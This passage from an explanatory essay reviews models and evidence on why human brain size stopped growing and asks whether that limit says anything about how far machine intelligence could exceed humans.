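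These calculations are about possible brains and don't show what stopped ours from growing. If a primate brain can work at 2,800 or 3,500 cm³, a physical limit at that size cannot explain why human brains stopped growing at about half that volume.

Signal delay and wiring could still have reduced the advantage of a larger brain well before they made it unworkable. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and thinks diminishing returns are more likely. Each additional neuron needs food and makes the brain harder to connect, so the next one improves fitness less. Some of the diminishing returns would then come from the speed and thickness of axons rather than from a lack of use for more intelligence. A system with faster or more compact wiring, such as a computer, might face them at a different size. But nobody has measured how much ability a slightly larger human brain would lose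 to delay and wiring, and both would change little in a brain 10% larger.

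## Simulations of how human brain size evolved

Studies of energy, childbirth, growth and heat mostly measure the drawbacks of a larger brain. To predict the size at which brains should stop getting larger, researchers also need to know the benefits, but they can't measure these by breeding hominins for brain size, as Kotrschal's team did with guppies. Comparisons across species can't show what happened in a single lineage, and they often leave cause and effect unclear. For example, if species with larger brains live in larger groups, large groups may have favoured larger brains, or larger brains may have let animals live in larger groups.

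McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem of explaining brain size to trying to understand racing cars by plotting engine size against the car's mass and shape. An engineer would learn more from a model that used physical laws to predict the best combination of these features. González-Forero and his collaborators have built such a model for the brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the general strategy simulation-based inference. Researchers specify different ways a process might work, generate artificial data from each, and keep the version that best matches the real data. Physicists used this strategy in discovering the Higgs boson. A good match shows that an explanation is possible, but a different model might match equally well.

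### Three tissues and one energy budget

*A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) describes the first version of what González-Forero calls the brain model. It simulates only females, who reproduce without mates. Each female's body is divided into brain, reproductive tissue and all other tissue. Her life follows five rules.

1. Her body size and her success at getting food set her energy budget. With M for body mass and e for efficiency, resting energy = K × e × M^β. This is Kleiber's law with e added. Efficiency runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that she succeeds at every attempt to get food.
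2. Upkeep comes first. A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Whatever remains goes to growth, and her genes determine how much each tissue gets at each age.
3. Part of the brain's energy goes to learning skills and remembering them. Learning stops when remembering uses up that whole share, so an adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain.
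4. Skill raises e, which enlarges the energy budget. While she is young, her mother's help makes up for some of her failures.
5. Her fertility is proportional to her reproductive tissue, and her chance of surviving is the same at every age.

A better brain therefore brings in more food, unlike in the feeding-time model. The simulations leave out childbirth and heat, and every simulated baby starts with a brain of modern human size.

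The team measures skill in terabytes, a unit that comes from the energy they assume it takes to store information. With their usual values, a kilogram of brain holds about 3.1 terabytes of food-getting skill, and a human brain about 4. (A rough estimate of what the human neocortex could store is 600.)

When simulated females got food entirely by their own efforts, they evolved brains as large as those of ancient humans. The largest brains evolved when food was moderately hard to get, skills were moderately effective and memory used a lot of energy. Memory had this effect because when each skill takes more energy to remember, a female needs more brain tissue to hold the same number of skills.

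### Foraging alone, together and against others

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) added other people to the simulation. A female now faced a mixture of four challenges: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing for it against another female, and competing for it with a partner against another pair. The researchers tried the full range of mixtures and compared the adult brain and body sizes that evolved with those of real hominins.

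The best match for *Homo sapiens* came from a mix of 60% solitary (or "ecological") challenges, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. The simulated brain weighed 1.28 kg, compared with 1.31 kg in real women.

These percentages describe how the simulated females divided their effort, not how much each challenge contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller because a female could rely on her partner's skill and spend less energy developing her own. Competition between groups also made brains smaller in the best-fitting version. Females who faced only ecological challenges evolved brains larger than ours, about the size of Neanderthals'.

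In the simulations, competition between individuals enlarged brains under some conditions, but the bodies that went with them were too small. Arms races between individuals failed to produce stable large brains, although many researchers have proposed that hominins drove up one another's brain size by trying to outwit each other. As everyone's skill rose, food became so hard to get that growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile, and females put their energy into reproducing early instead.

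This result counts against arms races over food, but the close match to human size is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers could vary three independent percentages and how skill translated into food to match two numbers for each species. McElreath calls ecological challenges the clear winner among those tested, but notes that the model leaves out culture and that some results are sensitive to details.

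### How quickly learning stops paying

Brains and bodies of modern human size evolved only if further learning kept paying fairly well. González-Forero and Gardner compared two curves. For ecological challenges, and leaving out the mother's help, efficiency is

e = c / (c + α)

where α is the difficulty of getting food and c is the female's competence. With x for skill and γ for how effective skill is, competence is e^(γx) on the weakly diminishing curve (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718) and x^γ on the strongly diminishing one. The table uses α = 1.15 and γ = 0.6, the usual values for the weak curve, and gives the strong curve the same values for illustration.

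| Skill gained since birth (terabytes) | Efficiency, weakly diminishing returns | Efficiency, strongly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 63% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | 91% | 70% |

Returns diminish on both curves, but the fourth terabyte adds 7 percentage points on the first and only 3 on the second. When the simulations included only ecological challenges and brain tissue needed the same amount of energy, the strong curve led to brains the size of a late *Homo erectus*'s and the weak curve to Neanderthal-sized brains. So in this model, energy use alone does not determine where brain growth stops.

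By a rough calculation, a brain 10% larger than 1.28 kg would hold about 0.4 terabytes more skill and raise efficiency on the weak curve by about 2%. For a 51 kg woman who uses 1,340 kcal a day at rest, that would bring in 27 kcal a day, almost the same as the 26 kcal the added tissue would use. On the strong curve, the same increase in skill would bring in about 19 kcal, less than the tissue uses. Such a close balance is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out the energy needed to grow the tissue and everything that happens before adulthood.

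The model also limits the benefit of skill, because efficiency can't exceed 100%. An adult who already gets 91% of the possible energy can increase that energy by at most 10%, however clever she becomes. Real people sometimes raised the maximum by inventing a better weapon or finding a way to eat something that had been poisonous. The model leaves out such inventions, so it is weak evidence about the value of intelligence far above the human level.

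González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture kept returns from falling too quickly, because a young person surrounded by skilled adults always has something useful left to learn. In their reconstruction, returns go from falling quickly to falling slowly between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. This timing fits the evidence from stone tools, whose complexity suggests that knowledge began to build up over generations around then. But the researchers chose the curve for each species because it gave the right brain size, and the simulation doesn't include people learning from each other.

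### A large brain as a by-product

The early versions assumed that evolution had reached its end point and calculated only that. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also simulated how brain size evolved over time. He let a population evolve under conditions that produce australopith-sized brains, then switched it to the conditions that had given the best match for *H. sapiens*. The average adult brain changed immediately to about 0.6 kg, because the same genes built a different body when more of the food depended on a female's own skill. It then evolved to about 1.3 kg.

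Selection in this simulation acts directly only on reproductive tissue, which González-Forero defines as ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg. Two females with equal numbers of follicles have equal fitness, whatever the size of their brains. Brain size changes only through its genetic link with follicles:

change in brain size ∝ sum over all ages of (link between brain size and follicles at that age × selection on follicles at that age)

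Genes that enlarged the brain tended to increase the number of follicles later in life, so selection for follicles enlarged the brain too. Without this link, brain size would not evolve in the simulations. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used for a by-product of selection on something else.

The brain is still useful in the model, because it finds the food that the follicles need. But the model assumes that survival never varies and that fertility depends only on follicles, so there can be no direct selection on the brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that this result is perhaps trivial in hindsight.

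The lack of a direct effect also doesn't rule out a balance of B′ and C′. In the invented example with B(x) = b ln x and C(x) = cx, let b ln x − cx be the number of follicles instead of fitness. Brain size then has no direct effect on fitness, but if genes could set brain size freely, it would still evolve to x = b/c, where marginal benefit equals marginal cost.

The balance can fail when genes cannot set brain size freely. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each place is a combination of traits and higher ground means more descendants. In the usual picture, a population climbs to a peak, but in González-Forero's picture, development can produce only some combinations of traits. These form a path across the landscape, and the population stops at the highest point on the path even if the ground beside it is higher.

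In the simulations, the brain's energy use affects the path evolution takes but has no direct effect on fitness. It can still lower fitness indirectly, because energy that goes to the brain cannot go to follicles. González-Forero calculated the overall effect on fitness at four points in the simulated history. A higher energy requirement for brain tissue slightly increased fitness at the very start and reduced it at the other three points.

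By the end of the human simulation, a slightly smaller brain would have raised fitness, but it did not evolve because no available genetic change could shrink the brain without also altering other traits. González-Forero suggests that part of this effect may come from holding the newborn's brain size fixed. More skill would still have helped at every age. If real evolution worked this way, the human brain could have ended up somewhat above or below the size at which the benefit and harm of a slight increase in brain size alone were equal, and its present size would be a less exact guide to either.

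There is little evidence for the genetic link in real people. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies of genes that affect both the brain and fertility, and a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and those active in the testes. Shared genes make a link plausible, but they don't show that selection for fertility enlarged the brain. An earlier analysis of fossils concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the increase, although it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter.

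### Comparison with the fossils

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated histories with the fossil record. To convert evolutionary steps into years, they assumed that a new gene variant takes 500 generations of 23 years to spread, which makes each step 11,500 years.

| Species | Simulated brain | Fossil brains |
|---|---|---|
| *H. habilis* | Swings between 400 and almost 1,000 g before settling | About 500 to 800 cm³ |
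| *H. ergaster* | Swings between 750 and over 1,000 g before settling | Mostly at the lower end of that range |
| *H. erectus* (Asia) | Rises quickly from 700 to 1,000 g | Slower increase |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | Full size within about 1.1 million years of the start | Full size only about 600,000 years ago, more than 2 million years after *Homo* appeared |
| Neanderthals | Full size within about 1.1 million years of the start | Still growing after 400,000 years ago |
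| *H. sapiens* | Peaks about 180,000 years ago, then loses 20 g | Larger decrease, within the last 10,000 years |

The human simulation follows the fossils fairly well, but several others do not. Changing the step length would not solve the problem. Doubling it would roughly fix the date for *H. heidelbergensis* but stretch the human history from 2.8 million years to well over 5 million. The swings in the two earliest species probably come from changing the conditions all at once, when in nature they would have changed gradually.

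The simulations also match childhood brain growth only partly. Simulated humans reach their adult brain size after the age of 12, which agrees better with recent brain scans than with older studies that put the age at 5 to 7. But their brains grow in spurts that researchers have not seen in real children, and the largest spurt comes too late.

The results depend on 26 parameters, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles sort by how they chose the values. (The groups they list add up to 28.)

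| How they set the value | Parameters |
|---|---|
| From measurements, mostly of human females | 12 |
| Partly from measurements, then adjusted by hand to fit human growth | 2 |
| Adjusted by hand to fit human growth | 5 |
| Chosen by hand, with almost no effect on adult size | 6 |
| Found by searching for the best match to adult brain and body size | 3 |

The seven parameters that the team adjusted by hand include the energy needed for learning and memory, the mother's help and the returns to learning. These matter most for the benefit of a larger brain and are the hardest to measure. The team tuned them to match human growth, so the simulation's resemblance to human growth is not an independent test of the model. Changing just one of the main parameters can make the simulated brain disappear.

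The result also depends on the starting point. Under the human conditions, a population whose ancestors had small bodies lost its brain altogether. The model is therefore better evidence that a set of causes could produce a human-sized brain than that those causes did, as González-Forero himself says. Testing many versions should become easier because a run now takes about four minutes instead of about three days.

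### When brains depend on shared knowledge

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) includes learning from others in its simulation. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or about 5 to 6 million years. Each individual inherits a brain size, which limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. It gains knowledge by working things out alone or by learning from others, first a parent and later other adults. Individuals who know more leave more offspring, and groups that know more can support more members.

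Larger brains raise the risk of dying before reproducing, and knowledge lowers it. With b for brain size and a for knowledge,

risk of death = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ sets how much knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 carries a 25% risk of death, and one of size 55 carries a 30% risk. If λ is 1, filling them with knowledge cuts those risks to about 9% and 11%. The larger brain is still the more dangerous one, so it can spread only if the extra knowledge brings enough extra offspring.

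In the simulations, an empty brain of size 100 is always fatal. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe this maximum as somewhat arbitrary because it only sets the scale, and it does not correspond to a volume in cubic centimetres. The squared term represents the combined drawbacks of a larger brain, including the need for more food, difficult births and slow development. A steeper, exponential rise gave similar results, but in both cases the researchers assumed that the drawbacks increase faster than brain size.

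The supply of knowledge also limits brain size. A child born with a larger brain than its parents' gains nothing from the extra space if nobody around it knows enough to fill it. Brain size can therefore stop increasing because the group has too little to teach, and increase again when people learn more or pass knowledge on more accurately. A population that loses knowledge, or starts to copy it badly, should evolve smaller brains.

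Social life seems to have opposite effects in the two models because they describe different kinds of help. In the cultural model, large groups favour larger brains because they hold more knowledge to learn, and each learner has to store that knowledge in her own brain. In González-Forero's model, cooperation leads to smaller brains because someone who forages with a skilled partner can rely on the partner's knowledge instead of learning it herself.

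Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that human brains stopped evolving to be larger because of biological limits, such as difficult births. They did not simulate this limit separately, and it is doubtful that difficult births limit adult brain size, because most of the brain's growth comes after birth. They propose that human knowledge then kept increasing because people specialised, taught more accurately and spent longer learning before having children. Specialisation would also have made a larger brain less useful, since each person needed to know only part of what the group knew.

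## Brain size and ability among people, past and present

A simulation of brain evolution requires an assumption about how much a larger brain increases ability. Researchers can test that assumption only in living people, by scanning their brains and giving them mental tests. People with larger brains score slightly higher on average, but this is weaker evidence about human evolution than it seems.

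### Brain volume and test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common "general intelligence", or g, and estimate it from a person's results on several tests. They measure the link between g and brain volume as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly.

A 1991 MRI study of only 20 healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and ability. Larger studies have found a weaker link. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The largest single sample comes from UK Biobank. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues,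 2019) used 18,426 volunteers aged 44 to 81 who had an MRI scan and had taken at least one of four tests. After adjusting for age and sex, it found a correlation of 0.276, with a margin of error from 0.252 to 0.300.

| Estimate | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined studies, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Combined studies, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Healthy adults from the 2015 set, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 |
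| UK Biobank, 2019 | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Combined studies, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

The estimates differ partly because the teams made different analytical choices. The teams that got 0.33 and 0.31 adjusted the correlation upward for samples in which people differed less than in the general population. Pietschnig's team repeated its calculation for 432 reasonable combinations of such choices. Most results were in the mid-0.20s, with a full range of 0.10 to 0.37. The team also found signs that researchers had published strong correlations more readily than weak ones.

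The correlation also depends on the quality of the tests. An earlier analysis of UK Biobank used only a two-minute reasoning test and found a correlation of 0.177. A short test measures ability imprecisely, which weakens any correlation with it. Cox and colleagues removed much of that imprecision by estimating g from four tests, so their 0.276 describes the link with underlying ability rather than with the score on any one test.

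### What a correlation of 0.276 means

IQ tests set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points. If brain volume is one standard deviation above average, the expected difference in score is

0.276 × 15 = 4.1 points

The share of the variation in scores that brain volume leaves unexplained is

1 − 0.276² = 0.92

or 92%. Even among people with exactly the same brain volume, scores would have a standard deviation of 14.4 points, barely less than the original 15. About 39% of people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would still score below 100.

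The UK Biobank brains averaged 1,168 cm³. The standard deviation was 111 cm³ for men and women together, but about 90 cm³ within one sex, because men's and women's brains differ in average size. A brain 10% larger than average would therefore be associated with a score about 5 points higher.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

No experimenter controlled these people's brain sizes, whereas breeders selected the guppies for large brains. A prosperous family might give its children both better food, which helps their brains grow, and better schooling, which raises their scores. Brain size and scores would then be correlated even if brain size had no effect on ability.

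Siblings share a home and parents, so comparing them removes most of this problem. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* compared 36 pairs of siblings and found that the one with the larger brain did not tend to score higher. But a study that small would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than four times out of five.

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the correlation within families was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both figures allow for imprecise measurement. If siblings vary in brain size and in ability to a similar degree, a correlation of 0.18 means about 2.7 points for each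 standard deviation of volume, instead of 4.1. Differences between families therefore probably explain some of the correlation in the general population.

The sibling result also rules out an explanation based on choice of partner. If intelligent people tended to have children with large-headed people, genes for both traits would turn up together in the population, even if neither trait affected the other. But each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who got the genes for a large head would be no more likely than a sibling to get the genes for intelligence. Lee and Morris (2025) make this argument in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, but note that something that differs between siblings could still affect both traits. A childhood illness is one possibility.

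Genetic data help with that problem. If brain size affects intelligence, every gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in some other way, such as by changing how synapses work. All 24 of the variants with the clearest links to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction.

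We would expect this pattern if larger brains make people somewhat more intelligent. However, Lee and Morris caution that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies, which include more variants. They suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, selection might have added those neurons without enlarging the rest of the brain.

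### Why this doesn't measure the value of a larger species-wide brain

The correlation between brain size and ability depends on how much brain size varies among people, as well as on how much ability each extra cubic centimetre adds. Suppose an extra 90 cm³ adds 4.1 points. If brain size varied half as much, the correlation would fall from 0.28 to about 0.14, even though an extra 90 cm³ would still add 4.1 points. If everyone's brain were the same size, there would be no correlation to measure. A low correlation is therefore compatible with a large benefit from enlarging every brain.

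The slope, in points per cubic centimetre, is a better guide than the correlation, but it can give the wrong prediction even for two groups of living people. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. The UK Biobank slope predicts that men would score nearly 6 points higher, yet studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

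The slope fails more obviously over the whole of human evolution. An australopith's brain was about 900 cm³ smaller than a living person's, or ten standard deviations of brain size among people today. Extending the slope that far predicts an IQ of 59 for an australopith. Most people with an IQ of 59 can talk and learn practical skills by being told how, and there is little evidence that australopiths could. Either each added cubic centimetre increased ability much more during human evolution than it does among people today, or the brain improved in other ways as it grew. The slope can't show which is true, and it is even less useful for predicting the abilities of brains larger than any that people have had.

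Living people also differ in brain size for reasons that would not apply to a species-wide increase. Harmful mutations or poor nutrition in childhood may leave a person with a small brain, and either could lower test scores in several ways at once. Selection for larger brains over thousands of generations would also have changed how the brain was wired, how long childhood lasted and what adults had to teach.

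Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how much ability improved evolutionary fitness. An IQ score ranks a person against others, and part of the advantage of being cleverer than one's neighbours disappears if they become cleverer too. But a whole group can benefit from one member's invention. Nobody knows how many more surviving children an extra 5 IQ points would have given an Ice Age forager, or whether that would have outweighed the need for another 30 kcal a day.

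### Head size when food became plentiful

If energy limited brain growth in childhood, better-fed children should grow larger brains without any change in their genes. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families from a town in Massachusetts since 1948, provides a rough test. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) compared MRI scans of 3,226 people born between the 1930s and the 1970s. It measured intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, but left out the lower part that holds the cerebellum, so its figures are not comparable with those for fossils.

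| | Born in the 1930s | Born in the 1970s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial volume (cm³) | 1,234 | 1,321 | +7.1% |
| The same, adjusted for height (cm³) | 1,238 | 1,315 | +6.2% |
| White matter (cm³) | 442 | 476 | +7.8% |
| Grey matter of the cortex (cm³) | 493 | 504 | +2.3% |

(The paper gives the rise in intracranial volume as 6.6%, which is the difference divided by the later figure instead of the earlier one.)

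Forty years is less than two generations, far too short for natural selection to produce such a change. DeCarli and colleagues attribute it to better conditions in early life, including health and education. The largest increase, 30 cm³, was between people born in the 1930s and those born in the 1940s, and each later increase was smaller.

Age at scanning is a possible source of error, because the oldest group averaged 70 and the youngest 46. Brains shrink in old age but skulls do not, so age should affect the intracranial volumes less than the tissue volumes. When the team compared only people scanned between ages 55 and 65, those born in the 1950s still had 1.7% more intracranial volume than those born in the 1940s. The participants were mostly white, healthy and well educated, so the trend may differ in other groups.

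The result suggests that conditions in childhood had kept people's heads somewhat smaller than their genes allowed. Poor nutrition is a plausible reason, since a young child's brain uses a large share of the body's energy. But the team did not measure diet, and children also had fewer serious infections and spent longer in school as the century went on.

The increase in head size is also modest, at 7%, even though most of these people could eat as much as they wanted. In a well-fed child, the genes that control growth stop the brain from enlarging further. Those genes may have evolved when food was scarce, so energy could still have limited brain size over evolutionary time. The Framingham trend shows that brain growth responds to living conditions, but not that a genetically larger brain would have led to more descendants.

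Only part of the extra space held extra brain. White matter and cortical grey matter accounted for about 46 of the 87 cm³, and the rest was deeper tissue or fluid. If all 87 cm³ were brain, the UK Biobank slope would predict a gain of about 4 IQ points.

### Neanderthals and the end of growth

Neanderthals evolved very large brains separately from our lineage. Tattersall gives an average of 1,567 cm³ for ten skulls from "classic" Neanderthals and late Neanderthals from further east, which is above the average for late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Brain size increased faster in Neanderthals than in any other species Püschel and colleagues studied, according to IFLScience's *Human brains grew steadily over millions of years*.

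Neanderthals had large brains but died out about 40,000 years ago, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with their brains, such as small and scattered populations.

Stibel dates the end of brain growth in our own lineage to about 100,000 years ago, much earlier than Gingerich's date of 10,000 years ago. Stibel's 2025 paper in *Brain and Cognition*, *Did increasing brain size place early humans at risk of extinction?*, also dates a slowdown to about 300,000 years ago. As Kara-Yakoubian reports, 690 of the skulls belonged to modern humans and only 99 to all other species of *Homo*, so the timing of the slowdown depends on fairly few fossils. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* (2025) finds a marked increase in brain volume after 400,000 years ago, around when hearths became common in cold regions. Both findings could be right if a burst of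 growth came before the slowdown.

Stibel attributes the later plateau to stabilising selection, in which people with average-sized brains leave more descendants than people with much larger or smaller ones. A steady average is weak evidence for this, because the average would also stay roughly the same, at least for a while, if brain size had stopped affecting fitness. Stabilising selection should also keep the range of brain sizes narrow, but testing that would require many well-dated skulls from each period.

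### Have brains shrunk since the Ice Age?

In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues analysed 985 fossil and recent skulls and concluded that human brains had shrunk within about the last 3,000 years. They proposed that people needed less brain once groups could store knowledge and make decisions together, and compared such groups to ant colonies. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski retested the claim in 2022 and found no such decrease, objecting that the original sample was heavily weighted towards very recent people. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had certainly shrunk and that only the date and the cause remained open.

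The dispute is partly about when brains shrank. They could have shrunk since the Ice Age without a sudden drop 3,000 years ago. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease over the last 10,000 years at 100 to 150 cm³, or about 10%. Tattersall's average for the late Ice Age is 169 cm³ larger than his average for today.

Some of that difference could come from the choice of skulls. In the Framingham sample, men's intracranial volume was 155 cm³ larger than women's. If three-quarters of the Ice Age skulls were male and half of the recent ones were, the Ice Age average would be about 39 cm³ too high. That would explain less than a quarter of the difference, so a real decrease since the Ice Age seems more likely than not. The evidence that it happened in the last 3,000 years is much weaker.

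Even if the decrease is real, it may not be genetic. In Framingham, the average changed by 87 cm³ in 40 years, more than half the decrease that researchers report over 10,000 years. If early farmers' children were hungrier or ill more often than Ice Age hunters' children, their heads could have been smaller even with the same genes.

### Rising costs, falling benefits or neither

In some explanations for the plateau and the decrease, large brains became harder to sustain, and in others they became less useful. A third group of explanations does not depend on a change in either.

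| Explanation | Fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warm climates made large brains harder to sustain | Rising costs | Earlier warm periods did not stop growth |
| Farming gave people poorer diets | Rising costs | Farming came too late for a peak 100,000 years ago |
| Tools, language and shared culture took over some of the brain's work | Falling benefits | Culture also gives a larger brain more to learn |
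| Groups stored knowledge and made decisions together | Falling benefits | The proposed date of the decrease is disputed |
| Bodies became smaller, and brains with them | Neither | Brains may have shrunk more than bodies did |
| Brain size changed largely by chance | Neither | Gingerich found growth too consistent for chance |
| The brain grew as a by-product of selection for fertility | Neither | There is little direct evidence of the genetic link |

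*Neuro-hormonal Regulation* supports the explanation from body size by linking the brain's earlier growth to larger bodies. But *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank worldwide after farming began, by more than the decrease in body size would predict. It also points out that this shrinkage fits poorly with the theory that living in large groups favours large brains, because farming brought people together in larger groups than ever.

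*Larger brain, smaller face* (University of Tübingen, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, reports that directed selection may explain far less of the growth in hominin brains than researchers have assumed. If brain size often changed by chance, a long pause in growth would need no special cause. The study's result conflicts with Gingerich's finding that two phases of growth differed significantly from random change, and the two analyses have yet to be reconciled.

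The table omits childbirth, slow maturation and the need for food because they were already drawbacks as brains evolved to be larger. They could have stopped the increase only if they became much more severe at the size brains had reached, or if circumstances made them worse. The large brains of Neanderthals and late Ice Age people are evidence against a sudden increase in severity near 1,350 cm³.

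A fall in the benefits of a larger brain fits the timing somewhat better, since people came to rely more on tools and on one another during the period when brain growth ended. But shared knowledge can also favour larger brains, as it does in Muthukrishna's simulation. The balance would depend on how much each person had to know and how much they could leave to others, neither of which can be determined from skulls.

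## Does a capped brain show that more intelligence would have paid?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design one cleverer still, which could then do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement helps in making the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the process to a nuclear reactor, whose reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out if it leads to fewer. Nobody knows the equivalent number for AI, so people have looked for clues in human evolution, including the fact that the brain stopped growing.

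### The argument step by step

The popular version is short. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level a temporary marker, set by things like slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. *Human-level is not the limit*, from the website AISafety.info, adds that an AI could be as big as a warehouse. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Human brains stopped growing because larger ones had become too hard to feed, give birth to and raise.
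2. Much larger brains would still have made people much more intelligent.
3. Much more intelligent people would have been much better at things like science and technology.
4. Machines don't share the body's limits.
5. Machines can therefore go well past the human level and gain a great deal by it.

Few writers defend every step of the argument from brain size. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the part about machines, listing limits on the brain's cell count, energy and signalling speed that other systems might escape. Other arguments for the same conclusion don't depend on why brains stopped growing. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues mainly from machines' speed and ability to copy themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at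 least for groups of AI systems, partly because their working memory can be so much larger than ours.

Yudkowsky thinks difficult births explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but he doubts that ordinary heads are at the limit, because many people have larger heads and their mothers survived the birth. He concludes that recent evolution has not selected strongly for larger brains. In a footnote, he adds that the benefits of more thinking, or of a larger brain, may have levelled off.

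Even if the body's limits did stop brain growth, it wouldn't follow that much larger brains would have been much more useful.

### Why people have not already evolved larger brains

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose testing any attempt to improve on the human body by asking why people haven't already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, people may want something other than more descendants, or engineers may have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

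Some of the conditions that limited brain size have changed. Food is now plentiful, surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal, and growing up slowly is much less dangerous. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, could be beneficial today even though it would have harmed early foragers.

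This reasoning is sound for a small increase. Brain size stops increasing where the added benefit of a slightly larger brain equals the added drawbacks, so if the drawbacks disappear, the whole benefit is gain. But the gain may be small. If energy were the only drawback, a 10% larger brain would have been worth about as much to a forager as the extra 30 kcal a day it used. The benefit must have been greater if a larger brain also delayed adulthood or made birth more dangerous. A cap is therefore evidence that a slightly larger brain would have been very useful only if the added drawbacks were also large.

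### Two curves that stop at the same size

A small increase also says little about a large one. Suppose that x is brain volume in cubic centimetres, and that benefits and costs are in arbitrary units of fitness. In one invented population the benefit rises in a straight line:

benefit = 2x, cost = x² / 1,350

In another, every doubling of brain size brings the same benefit:

benefit = 2,700 ln x, cost = 2x

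With the straight line, the marginal benefit is always 2 and the marginal cost is 2x / 1,350. With the logarithm, the marginal benefit is 2,700 / x and the marginal cost is always 2. Both brains stop growing at 1,350 cm³, where one more cubic centimetre adds 2 units of both benefit and cost.

| Brain size compared with 1,350 cm³ | Benefit added, straight line | Benefit added, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
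| 10% larger | 270 | 257 |
| Twice as large | 2,700 | 1,871 |
| 10 times as large | 24,300 | 6,217 |
| 100 times as large | 267,300 | 12,434 |

The drawbacks of a larger brain stopped growth in both populations, and in both cases a machine without those drawbacks would benefit from growing further. But a tenfold increase would add nearly four times as much benefit on the straight line as on the logarithm, and a hundredfold increase would add more than 20 times as much.

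Even biologists who knew everyone's brain size and number of surviving children would find it hard to tell the two populations apart. A brain 10% above the best size lowers net fitness by 13.5 units in the straight-line population and by 12.7 in the logarithmic one.

The logarithmic curve still allows for large gains from bigger brains. On that curve, going from a chimpanzee-sized brain of 400 cm³ to 1,350 cm³ brings a gain of about 3,300 units, and a further tenfold increase in size would bring nearly twice that gain. But a brain of 1,350 cm³ could also result from a curve that went flat at 1,500 cm³. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) similarly argues that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to a limit, and little reason to think that any limit must be far above it.

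### What past growth adds

Yudkowsky has a better argument, based on the brain's growth rather than its final size. Suppose a mutation lets a smaller brain do the same thinking. The brain should then shrink if more thinking is of little use, but grow if more thinking is very useful, because each bit of tissue now does more (economists call this the Jevons paradox). Hominin brains grew, so he infers that the benefits of more thinking were not falling sharply.

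The two invented populations show how much this can establish.

| Change | Best size, straight line (cm³) | Best size, logarithm (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Costs fall by half | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Each cubic centimetre does the work of two | 2,700 | 1,350 |

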